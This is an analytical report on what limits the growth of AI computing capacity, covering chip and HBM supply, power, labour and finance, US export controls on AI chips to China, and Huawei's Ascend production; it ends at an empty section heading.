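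Older factories are another possible source of chips. Dwarkesh Patel suggested in the interview that 7-nanometre lines, which don't need EUV, might add 50 or 100 gigawatts. He pointed out that Nvidia's 7-nanometre A100 is only about three times slower than the newer B100 when both use the same number format. Dylan Patel replied that the real gap is larger because big models run on many chips at once. Data moves at tens of terabytes per second within a chip but only about 100 gigabytes per second between racks, so dividing a model among more, weaker chips wastes time. He said, for example, that Blackwell can run some models 20 times faster than the older Hopper generation.

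That example partly undermines his argument. Hopper and Blackwell use the same family of manufacturing processes, so most of the twentyfold gain must come from better design and networking. Nvidia could reuse some of those improvements in a new 7-nanometre chip. The stronger objection is that such a chip would still need HBM, so old processor factories would not help while memory is the limit.

A gigawatt is also a poor measure of computing. AI chips now use roughly one watt per square millimetre of silicon. Patel says that doubling this, with better cooling, might make each chip only 20% faster. Chips from the same wafers would then draw up to twice as many gigawatts but do only a fifth more work. More efficient designs increase the computing done with each gigawatt without changing the number of gigawatts. The ceiling limits how many chips the industry can make, but those chips will keep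 improving.

### Could electricity run short first?

Patel expects electricity to be a serious nuisance but not the limit. Only three companies make the large, efficient gas turbines that power plant operators prefer, and they can supply about 60 gigawatts a year for all customers. But SemiAnalysis tracks 16 makers of gas-fired generating equipment, which includes converted aircraft engines and ship engines. Fuel cells, solar panels and batteries can add more. Patel expects about half of the capacity added by the end of the decade to have on-site generators, which avoids the wait for a grid connection.

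These alternatives cost more, but AI companies can afford them. An efficient gas plant costs about $1,500 per kilowatt, while the alternatives cost up to $3,500. For one gigawatt, the difference is up to $2 billion, or 4% of a $50 billion project. If the price of electricity doubled, the cost of running an H100 would rise only from $1.40 to about $1.50 an hour.

The existing grid also has spare capacity most of the time, because utilities build for the hottest days, when demand is 10% to 20% above its usual level. Patel argues that enough batteries and backup plants to cover those few peak hours would free about 20% of the US grid, or 200 gigawatts, though he concedes that the regulation would be difficult.

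Workers may be harder to find than generators. At its peak, the 1.2-gigawatt site that Crusoe is building for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, had about 5,000 workers. Building 100 gigawatts a year this way would take more than 400,000 people, and the United States has only around 800,000 electricians. Data-centre companies hope to need fewer workers on site by having factories, many of them in Asia, assemble whole rows of servers with the power and cooling already connected.

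The International Energy Agency (IEA) is much more cautious. In November 2026 it projected that data centres would use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, with AI responsible for about three quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. It named slow grid connections and shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging as limits. The IEA also says in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that bottlenecks have made the fastest near-term growth less likely, though growth could be faster after 2030.

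The IEA's projection is hard to reconcile with the forecasts from chip analysts. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (Enlit World, 2026). Three quarters of the rise to 1,000 terawatt-hours is about 386 terawatt-hours, or a constant draw of 44 gigawatts. If AI data centres averaged 60% of their full power, that would allow about 73 gigawatts of new capacity over five years. At the 20 to 30 gigawatts a year that Patel describes, the industry would add that much in about two and a half to three and a half years.

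So either construction will slow sharply before 2030 or the IEA's projection is too low. The largest projects have not slowed so far. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record for power capacity at a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. But a few giant sites with their own generators can keep growing while hundreds of ordinary projects wait for the grid, so this record is not enough to show that the projection is too low.

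### Could money run short first?

At $50 billion per gigawatt, the 200 gigawatts a year that the EUV machines could support would cost $10 trillion. Even half of that would cost $5 trillion a year, which is around 4% of the world's annual economic output and about five times the 2026 level of AI investment, roughly $1 trillion. Cheaper chips would help, and memory makers and Nvidia have wide profit margins to cut, but the amount lenders will provide could well limit growth before ASML's output of EUV machines does.

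The Information has already called capital, not compute, the main bottleneck. It cites a McKinsey projection of 156 gigawatts of data-centre demand by 2030. Meeting that demand could take nearly $7 trillion of investment.

Recent deals suggest that money is still available. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (August 2026) examined how Anthropic is paying for its data centres. The company announced $50 billion of investment in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Investors have since agreed to lend nearly $50 billion, much of it before Anthropic's revenue rose above $47 billion a year.

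About $34.5 billion of this pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs. A separate company borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, Google's design partner, guarantees $30 billion of the loans, so it would cover part of the losses if Anthropic stopped paying. Lenders charged 5.75% on most of the guaranteed debt. They wanted 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that has no guarantee and is repaid last. A further $15.2 billion pays for five data centres, with Google guaranteeing part of the rent.

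Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit. That is reasonable for the next year or two, but the arrangement depends on guarantors with strong finances. Broadcom and its partners hope to support more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. At the same cost per gigawatt, that would take up to $700 billion in loans, and Broadcom would have to guarantee about $600 billion if it covered the same share. Lenders would surely question whether one company could honour guarantees that large.

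In November 2026 the Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that trouble in one area could spread, according to the Reuters article *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. Broadcom's guarantee is circular because the company profits from selling the chips and would also bear the loss if the buyer failed.

A shortage of money would also act differently from the other limits. If lenders lost confidence, new orders could stop within months, leaving chipmakers with factories they no longer needed. A shortage of EUV machines, by contrast, slows growth gradually and can be predicted from ASML's order book.

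### Why growth may slow even without a hard limit

Epoch AI has argued that longer lead times alone will slow the growth of computing power. Investors prefer to expand in steps and check the returns before paying for the next one. When an AI company could rent its chips, each step took almost no time. As the steps grow to include building data centres, power plants and chip factories, investors wait longer to see the returns. Epoch AI estimates that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the lead time.

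OpenAI had around $15 billion worth of computing equipment in 2025, and that amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but Epoch AI expects growing delays to postpone this until about 2035. Epoch AI is more confident that there will be a delay than it is about the length.

The Anthropic deals weaken this argument because investors committed the money before seeing returns. Long-term memory contracts weaken it too. But committing money early only removes the wait for a decision, and does not shorten the four years a factory may take to build. Epoch AI's estimate for 2035 therefore looks too slow, but its general point still holds for chips.

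Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which accompanies a scenario about Europe's future in AI, also expects a slowdown, mainly because of limits on EUV lithography. It projects that the world's AI capacity will grow from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to around 370 in 2031, with yearly growth falling from about 2.2-fold to 1.25-fold. It estimates that EUV machines could make 390 to 430 gigawatts of AI chips over those years if half the machines were used for AI. The forecast uses Patel's estimate for EUV machines, so it does not independently support his argument.

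### Different limits in different places

While chips are scarce, a data centre that misses its grid connection does not necessarily reduce the world's AI capacity, because another site can take the chips. Europe 2031 therefore assumes that building more data centres in Europe would change where the chips go but not how many the industry makes. Electricity limits total capacity only when too few sites worldwide have power for the chips being made, and chips begin to pile up in warehouses.

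Local electricity shortages are already severe. The IEA found that planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what their grids can support. China is instead short of chips, because it cannot buy EUV machines. Europe 2031 puts China's share of the world's AI capacity at about 11% measured in gigawatts but only 5% measured in computing power, because Chinese chips use more electricity for the same work.

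Worldwide, memory and 3-nanometre factories are likely to remain the limit through 2027, because new ones can't open much sooner regardless of spending. From 2028, the limit will depend on how much money is available. If investment keeps growing by about half each year, chipmakers will need every EUV machine ASML can build. If it grows much more slowly, the new factories will catch up with demand, and the machines may never become the limit.

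## How US export controls move chips and memory between buyers

A shortage limits how many AI chips the industry can make, but governments influence who gets them. The United States has the most influence because almost every advanced chip depends on American designs, software or factory tools. Since 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, has used that influence mainly to keep AI chips from China. American chip designers have bought most of the memory that Chinese companies can no longer buy, though hundreds of thousands of finished chips have also sat in warehouses.

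### How the rules define controlled chips and memory

BIS rates an accelerator by its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

Multiplying by the number of bits makes chips comparable across number formats, because a processor can usually do about twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones. Nvidia's H200 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 15,832 (1,979 × 8). A chip needs a licence for China if its TPP is 4,800 or more, a threshold that the A100 from 2020 just passes at 4,992. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 but below 4,800 also needs one if it has at least 5.92 TPP per square millimetre of silicon. Without this second test, a seller could avoid the rule by dividing one large processor into several small ones.

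For HBM, which BIS added in December 2024, the test is speed relative to size:

memory bandwidth density = gigabytes per second / square millimetres

The export controls apply to memory with a bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*. A 12-layer HBM3E stack moves about 1,200 gigabytes per second and covers roughly 110 square millimetres, so its density is about 11. An ordinary DDR5 die has a density of less than 0.2. The controls therefore cover all the HBM in modern accelerators but not ordinary DRAM.

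The rule applies to Samsung and SK hynix even though they make most of their HBM in South Korea, because BIS used a provision that extends US jurisdiction to certain foreign-made goods that depend on American technology (Covington, 2024). Memory already packaged inside an accelerator doesn't need its own licence, so the limits on the accelerator determine whether it can go to China.

### How the early limits wasted memory

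The first controls on AI chips, in October 2022, led Nvidia to design slower versions for China. BIS tightened the limits a year later, and Nvidia responded with the H20, which had 96 gigabytes of HBM and 4 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, but a TPP of only about 2,400. The H20 suited Chinese companies that wanted to run models, because generating text depends heavily on memory speed.

The H20 was a poor use of scarce memory by another measure. It had about 25 TPP for each gigabyte of HBM, compared with 112 for the H200, so the same memory could have supported more than four times as much processing in H200s. Because the export limits covered only processing power, they had encouraged Nvidia to build a chip that used a lot of HBM, which was in short supply.

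In April 2025 the US government required a licence for the H20 too, which left Nvidia with the unsold stock that Epoch AI included in its estimates. The government allowed sales again that summer in return for a share of the revenue, but Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

### The H200 policy

President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers. The US government would receive 25% of the proceeds, according to JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the policy into effect on 15 January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials had previously applied a presumption of denial, meaning they would normally refuse applications. They now judge applications case by case if the chip's total processing performance (TPP) is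 below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6.5 terabytes per second.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Policy for sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | about 2,400 | 4 TB/s | Case by case |
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 4.8 TB/s | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6 TB/s | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | 8 TB/s | Presumption of denial |

Under the bandwidth limit, a seller can no longer make up for a slow processor with very fast memory. An independent American laboratory must also test samples of each shipment, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

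Companies applied to sell 3.4 million chips to China, and BIS approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026). BIS issued these approvals from December 2025 to May 2026. They included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). Kessler, who heads BIS, pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

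If all 879,000 approved chips were H200s, they would have a combined memory bandwidth of about 4.2 million terabytes per second, equal to 6% of Epoch AI's total for all AI chips shipped since 2022. Europe 2031 put China's share of the world's AI computing power at about 5%. Memory bandwidth and computing power are different measures, but together the two figures suggest that the approved chips could have roughly doubled China's share.

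### What actually reached China

An approval is only permission to sell. The entries in the committee's records are labeled "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), and publicly reported deliveries are far smaller than the number approved.

The Chinese government accounts for much of the gap. In January 2026 it allowed ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy more than 400,000 H200s (TRT World, *China approves first Nvidia H200 chip imports as Beijing recalibrates AI policy*, 2026). But in late February a US official told Congress that Nvidia had still sold none (Bloomberg Government, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). By May the Commerce Department had cleared around ten Chinese companies, but no chips had been delivered (Shepardson and Freifeld). In July, Kessler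 said shipments had begun but called them "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026).

ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s by August, according to a Financial Times report covered by The Standard. Those 20,000 chips equal about 2% of the number BIS had approved. The US had cleared each company to buy up to 100,000, but Beijing wanted them to keep most of the chips outside mainland China to leave room for domestic chipmakers.

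That conflicts with the US rule, which still presumes denial when a Chinese company wants the chips for a site outside China. Companies can satisfy both governments by using the chips in Hong Kong. Chinese regulators allow this because Hong Kong lies outside the mainland's customs border, while US export rules treat it as part of China.

*China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments* (Goel, 2026) reports that Nvidia had about 500,000 H200s in stock, mostly for Chinese customers. They contained about 70 million gigabytes of HBM, enough for roughly 245,000 B300s. Nvidia could have offered these chips to American customers, but by August it had evidently either not found other buyers for most of them or chosen to wait to sell them in China.

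### Do American buyers come first?

Several conditions in the January rule are meant to protect American customers. An exporter must certify that:

- sales to China will not delay any American order for the company's advanced chips, "taking into account normal lead times";
- production for China will not use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users;
- total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States.

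Under the cap, selling 879,000 chips to China would require selling at least 1.76 million of the same products in the United States, and selling all 3.4 million would require at least 6.8 million US sales. That many H200s would have almost half the combined memory bandwidth of all AI chips shipped worldwide since 2022, so the cap alone would probably have blocked many of the requested sales. Some of the requests may also have been inflated.

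The condition on delays could be much stricter, depending on what counts as a normal lead time. Two H200s contain almost as much HBM as one B300, and both chips use HBM3E. If memory is the limit, making 100,000 new H200s for China would therefore mean about 49,000 fewer B300s for other customers, some of whom would have to wait longer. An exporter could argue that a long wait is normal during a shortage, while a strict official could refuse every licence until the queue was gone.

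The capacity condition is narrower because it covers only contract chipmakers such as TSMC and doesn't mention HBM or packaging. Nvidia makes the H200 with older processes than it uses for Rubin, so H200 exports could meet this condition while using memory that American buyers want. The more general ban on delays would have to cover that case.

Nvidia told Reuters that licensed H200 sales would have "no impact" on its ability to supply American customers. That is plausible for the 500,000 chips it already has in stock, but they would cover only 57% of the approved total. Building the rest would take another 53 million gigabytes of HBM.

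The GAIN AI Act, which the Senate included in its annual defence bill in October 2025, would have required chipmakers to offer their products to American buyers before selling them to China. Congress left the act out of the final bill that December. In a severe shortage, such a law could work almost as a ban on sales to China, because American buyers might take the entire supply.

The main chip-export bill of 2026 would give Congress 30 days to block individual licences and would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least two years, as Forkast and Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia's China Win (2)* (2026) reported. A House committee approved it by 42 votes to 2 in January, according to Roll Call (2026). In July a Senate committee advanced a defence bill that included it, but that bill is still several steps from becoming law. Unlike the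 GAIN AI Act, the chip-export bill would not give priority to American buyers, whose protection still comes from the certifications in the January rule.

### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy a Blackwell chip could legally rent one in another country. BIS had concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Operators such as Singapore-based Megaspeed filled data centres across Southeast Asia with Nvidia chips and rented the chips to Chinese technology companies (TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*).

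In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but took a year and a half to issue a replacement. In that time, billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used, according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

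On 16 November, the Bureau of Industry and Security made public its replacement for the Diffusion Rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect three days later. The new rule formally repeals the old one and adds two main restrictions.

Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, where BIS sees an unacceptable risk of diversion to China. Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. An American cloud company can therefore keep expanding in Malaysia without these licences, while a Malaysian competitor must apply for them.

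A separate restriction applies to data centres anywhere outside the United States, including American-owned ones. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. That is about 760 H200s or 330 B200s, which draw around one megawatt including cooling and other equipment. A large AI site is hundreds of times that size. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), operators can't avoid the limit by spreading the chips over several sites if the sites work together as one system. The restriction also applies if the operator takes on Chinese customers after the chips arrive.

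Data centres that already provide that much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", so they could lose access to new chips. Commercial recommender systems are exempt, which means a Chinese company can still rent chips abroad to choose the products or videos it shows its users. BIS will have to check that customers don't use the same chips to train other models.

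Washington could still change the rule, as BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Lawyers at Morrison Foerster advise companies to consider commenting on the 12 million limit, and say some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier data-centre deals are open to dispute. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), Trump said on 20 November that the United States would not allow data centres "to go into other countries" and promised large penalties. He gave no details and said he had not briefed his own officials. Taken literally, his statement would go far beyond the rule, which exempts American operators in the five countries.

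The politics may favour further restrictions. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, although the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally does this, as its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) acknowledges. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for sales to China, had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive days earlier. Kate Koren, a former Commerce official, told Reuters that policy was shifting towards tighter controls.

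### Where the freed supply goes

A ban on sales to one group of customers reduces total output only if other buyers don't want all of the supply it frees up. Suppose memory makers can equip 10 million accelerators a year, Chinese companies want 3 million and everyone else wants 12 million. If China would have received 2 million in an open market, a ban sends those 2 million to other buyers, and the total remains 10 million. But if everyone else wanted only 8 million, parts for 2 million accelerators would go unsold under the ban, and the makers would cut production.

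HBM came close to the first case in 2025. The new controls took effect on 2 December 2024, but companies had until 31 December to comply with most of them (Bureau of Industry and Security's *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C71* (2024)). Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million HBM stacks, worth about $1.4 billion, to Chinese customers that month. Worldwide HBM sales averaged $1.5 billion a month in 2024. Chinese buyers were evidently stockpiling before the deadline.

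The four big American designers then raised their share of the world's HBM from 64% at the end of 2024 to 97% a year later. Epoch's annual figures give an idea of how much of this came from other buyers:

| HBM purchases | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon | $12.1 billion | $31.5 billion | +$19.4 billion |
| All other buyers | $5.9 billion | $3.5 billion | −$2.4 billion |
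| World total | $18 billion | $35 billion | +$17 billion |

Only about an eighth of the four designers' increase matched a fall in other buyers' spending, and the rest came from growth in supply. A fairer comparison includes the growth that the other buyers missed. If they had kept their one-third share of the market, they would have spent about $11.5 billion in 2025, or $8 billion more than they did. That difference equals about a quarter of what the American designers bought. The controls caused only part of the shift, because the designers also needed much more memory for each chip and could outbid most other customers.

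Freed memory can take time to reach a new buyer. Samsung's December shipments averaged $200 a stack, which suggests many were older types of HBM that Nvidia's newest chips couldn't use. Samsung had to make newer memory and get it through customer qualification before it could replace Chinese orders with American ones. China's stockpile also delayed the ban's effect there, because Chinese chipmakers could keep using those stacks long after December.

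Finished chips are harder to redirect than memory. Nvidia could not easily recover the HBM in its unsold H20s and H200s for use in other products. When a government changes its policy after production has begun, the chips may sit idle for months, and during that time the effect is the same as lower output. Frequent reversals may therefore waste more supply than a stable rule, whether strict or permissive, because chipmakers can plan production around a stable rule.

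The November rule also affects chips already running. If an operator in Malaysia stops serving Chinese companies, it can rent the same chips to someone else almost at once. The capacity affected is probably small by world standards. At $50 billion per gigawatt, $10 billion of data-centre investment buys 200 megawatts, or about 1% of the capacity that Patel expects the industry to add in 2026. The rule could cause some waste if operators in the five countries have electricity but must wait for licences. But as long as chips are scarcer than powered sites, data centres elsewhere can use the chips.

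### The case for and against the controls

Supporters of the controls want the United States to keep its lead in computing power. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, told Congress that H200 sales would "supercharge" China's military modernisation, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). In November, a group of senators cited estimates that China's best AI is six to nine months behind America's. The shortage strengthens the case for the controls because selling chips to China now leaves less memory for American companies, which it would not do if parts were plentiful.

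Opponents argue that bans cost American companies revenue and push China to develop its own chips. Kessler defended the H200 policy in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), saying that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Huang similarly said that American companies needed to compete abroad to hold back Chinese rivals.

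The revenue argument is fairly weak during a shortage. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron can sell nearly everything they make to buyers other than Chinese AI companies, and Nvidia can put its memory and wafers into newer chips for other customers. The exception is stock that a company has already built for China. Lost sales would matter much more in a glut, when Chinese orders might keep factories busy and help pay for new ones.

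The argument about self-reliance is more serious, but the H200 episode gives it little support. When the United States offered better chips, Beijing limited imports to protect its own manufacturers. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), Chinese chips had taken over the domestic market by the time the first H200s arrived. Years of American restrictions may have made Beijing more determined to do without Nvidia, but lifting some of them in 2026 did not change that. The episode also weakens the warnings about H200 sales, at least for now, because so few of the chips have reached China.

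## What limits China's own production of AI chips

Few of the H200s that the US approved have reached China, so the country still has to make most of its own accelerators. Huawei's Ascend chips account for about 80% of domestic output by computing power, according to Epoch AI. Huawei can probably get enough processor silicon to make several times as many Ascends as it does now, but it can't get enough HBM.

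### How many accelerators Huawei makes

Huawei doesn't publish production figures, so Epoch AI infers its output of Ascend AI chips mainly from the memory available. It estimates how much memory each source can supply and divides that by the amount each Ascend model needs. Its middle estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascend chips, up from 800,000 in 2025. Nvidia sold 4.5 million accelerators in 2025, and Epoch expects it to make 5.9 million in 2026.

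Epoch compares chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's calculating speed by that of Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Both versions of Huawei's newest chip, the 950, count as about half an H100. The last column below uses that figure to split Epoch's total among the models.

| Model | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | DRAM other than HBM, probably Chinese | 750,000 | about 380,000 |
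| 910C | Foreign HBM that Chinese firms stockpiled or smuggled by the end of 2025 | 430,000 | about 340,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from the Chinese makers CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | about 120,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | about 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Epoch's total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. But half of that total is 950PR chips, a figure that comes from a press report of Huawei's plans. Epoch also calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative, because it infers the volume from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors.

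An earlier Bloomberg report put Huawei's 2026 plan much lower, at about 600,000 910Cs and at most 1.6 million dies for the whole Ascend line, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. The 910C and the 950 each use two dies, so 1.6 million dies would make only about 800,000 chips.

Huawei's expected revenue provides a rough check on Epoch's estimate of its chip sales. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expects about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, which is $8,000 per chip if it sells 1.5 million. That is far below the price of a 950DT. Cheaper models may make up most of the sales, Huawei may be selling fewer chips than Epoch estimates, or it may be keeping some for its own cloud business, which would also lower the average.

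Cambricon, one of the smaller designers, set a target of 500,000 chips for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Its latest sales fell short of expectations as chip supply tightened.

### Why processors are not the main limit

Huawei's main supplier of processor dies is SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometres and below would grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Production of Huawei's Ascend chips would need at most 20,000 wafers a month.

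How many chips those wafers yield depends on the size of the die. If defects fall at random, the share of dies without one is

good dies = e^(−defects per square millimetre × area)

Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone chip with a 70% yield. At the same defect density, an 800-square-millimetre die would yield only 12%. Huawei's older 910C has dies of about 665 square millimetres, which would yield 18%, while the 950's dies of about 400 square millimetres would yield 35%. Epoch thinks Huawei shrank the dies to improve yield.

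Under the fixed-proportions rule, memory limits accelerator production in 2026. About 140 of the 950's dies fit on a wafer, so at a 35% yield, 20,000 wafers a month would supply about 12 million good dies a year. With two dies per chip and a fifth of the chips lost in packaging, that is enough for 4.7 million accelerators, about three times as many as the memory supports. The die yield would have to drop to about 11% before processors became the limit.

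Huawei had also stockpiled over 2.9 million foreign dies from TSMC despite the export controls, according to SemiAnalysis figures in The Decoder. SemiAnalysis expected the dies to run out by the middle of 2026. Chip output in earlier years therefore overstates what Chinese factories could make at the time.

Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis both name HBM as the scarcest input for Huawei. Tom's Hardware says Cambricon is limited first by SMIC's capacity and yields, and second by memory. These accounts can both be right, since Cambricon has to compete with Huawei for SMIC's wafers.

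### How many accelerators the stockpile could support

Chinese companies bought about 13 million HBM stacks in the last months of 2024, before the US ban took effect. Epoch AI assumes that 80% went to Huawei, that each stack holds 16 gigabytes, and that 80% of chips survive packaging. The number of accelerators that Huawei could still build at the start of 2026 follows from what it had already used:

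- Huawei's share: 13 million × 0.8 = 10.4 million stacks
- 300,000 Ascend 910Bs with four stacks each: 1.2 million / 0.8 = 1.5 million stacks
- 610,000 Ascend 910Cs with eight stacks each: 4.88 million / 0.8 = 6.1 million stacks
- Left over: 10.4 − 1.5 − 6.1 = 2.8 million stacks
- Further 910Cs: 2.8 million × 0.8 / 8 = 280,000

The remaining 150,000 of the 430,000 910Cs in the table depend on memory smuggled in 2025.

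A small error in the estimate of the stockpile greatly changes how much is left. SemiAnalysis estimated that there were about 11.4 million Samsung stacks, according to Design & Reuse's *China's AI Chip Ambitions Limited by HBM Memory Supply, Notes Report*. If that were the whole stockpile, the remainder would be enough for only about 150,000 more 910Cs. On either figure, the stockpile runs out in 2026. Huawei can't use these older stacks in the 950DT, which needs larger and faster ones.

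### China's own high-bandwidth memory

CXMT is the fourth-largest DRAM maker in the world, with 10% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, but it is new to HBM. Earlier in 2026, its HBM3 was still in testing, and industry sources thought mass production was unlikely that year, according to Wccftech's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*. In October, sources told Reuters that CXMT would begin limited production of the next generation, HBM3E, within two months (Popa (2026), in *CXMT to start AI memory production*). Only 20% to 30% of its output worked, compared with around 70% at SK hynix. In tests, its HBM3E performed more like SK hynix's older HBM3.

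At those yields, CXMT has to process 2.3 to 3.5 times as many wafers as SK hynix for each working product. Hess (2026), in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*, sees CXMT's decision to start production anyway as a sign of how short China's supply is. CXMT may care less about profit than about gaining production experience, because a manufacturer improves its yield mostly by running the line.

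Epoch AI uses a SemiAnalysis forecast that CXMT will raise its HBM capacity from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI treats these as year-end rates and assumes it takes five months to turn a wafer into a finished Ascend. These two assumptions alone reduce its 2026 estimate for chips with Chinese HBM by three-quarters.

Even the lower figure may be too high. The 240,000 950DTs would need at least 960,000 working HBM stacks. But on 25 November, Downing (2026) reported in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese maker yet had HBM in volume. Even if none of these chips appeared in 2026, Huawei's total computing output would fall by only about 14%, because most of that output comes from chips that use other memory.

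Huawei has responded by designing the 950 in two versions. The 950PR has 128 gigabytes of memory Huawei calls HiBL 1.0, which moves 1.6 terabytes per second, half as much as the 910C's memory. Epoch thinks HiBL 1.0 is closer to the low-power DRAM in phones than to HBM, partly because a purported photograph shows the modules too far from the processor to be HBM. Huawei intends the 950PR for processing prompts, which takes many calculations per byte of data moved. It uses faster memory, which moves 4 terabytes per second, in the 950DT, the version for generating answers.

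*Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Huawei also plans to present an HBM design with 4,096 data connections, twice as many as HBM4, at a conference in February 2027. Such a paper can show that a design works, but not that anyone can mass-produce it.

The shortage is also raising prices. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) reported in September that Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a 950DT, 20% to 50% more than two months earlier. Epoch had assumed a price of $20,000, which would give the 950DT as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300. At the new price, it offers about half as much as the B300.

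### Making advanced chips without EUV

SMIC has no EUV machines, so it prints its finest patterns with deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light, which has a wavelength of 193 nanometres, compared with 13.5 for EUV. The best DUV machines put a film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image, a method called immersion. Even these machines can't print the densest layers in one pass, so SMIC splits the pattern into several coarser ones and prints them one after another. This is called multipatterning.

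This works, but it raises costs. A layer can take four DUV passes instead of one EUV pass, with extra etching in between. Every pass has to line up with the others, so more dies fail. Tom's Hardware reports a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend takes about eight months from the start of the wafer to the finished package, compared with three months for similar processes at TSMC. A slow line also makes yields harder to improve, because engineers wait longer to find out whether a change worked.

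SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors per square millimetre, while the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin fits about 224 million. A Chinese designer therefore needs about twice the silicon for the same circuit, and larger dies are more likely to have defects. Epoch AI expects SMIC to stay at the equivalent of 5 nanometres until at least the end of the decade, and expects China to produce its own EUV machines only after 2030.

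Memory makers depend on different tools. China can still import most of the machines that bond and align stacked chips, but the United States restricts exports of the American tools that etch vias and fill them with copper. CXMT needs these tools to convert DRAM lines to HBM, so the controls make that conversion harder. But the Japanese company Tokyo Electron can still sell China etching machines that its American rival Lam Research can't.

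Chinese toolmakers are trying to fill the gaps. Naura introduced a machine for hybrid bonding in March 2026, and The Decoder reports that Huawei has set up its own equipment company, SiCarrier.

### The fight over older machines

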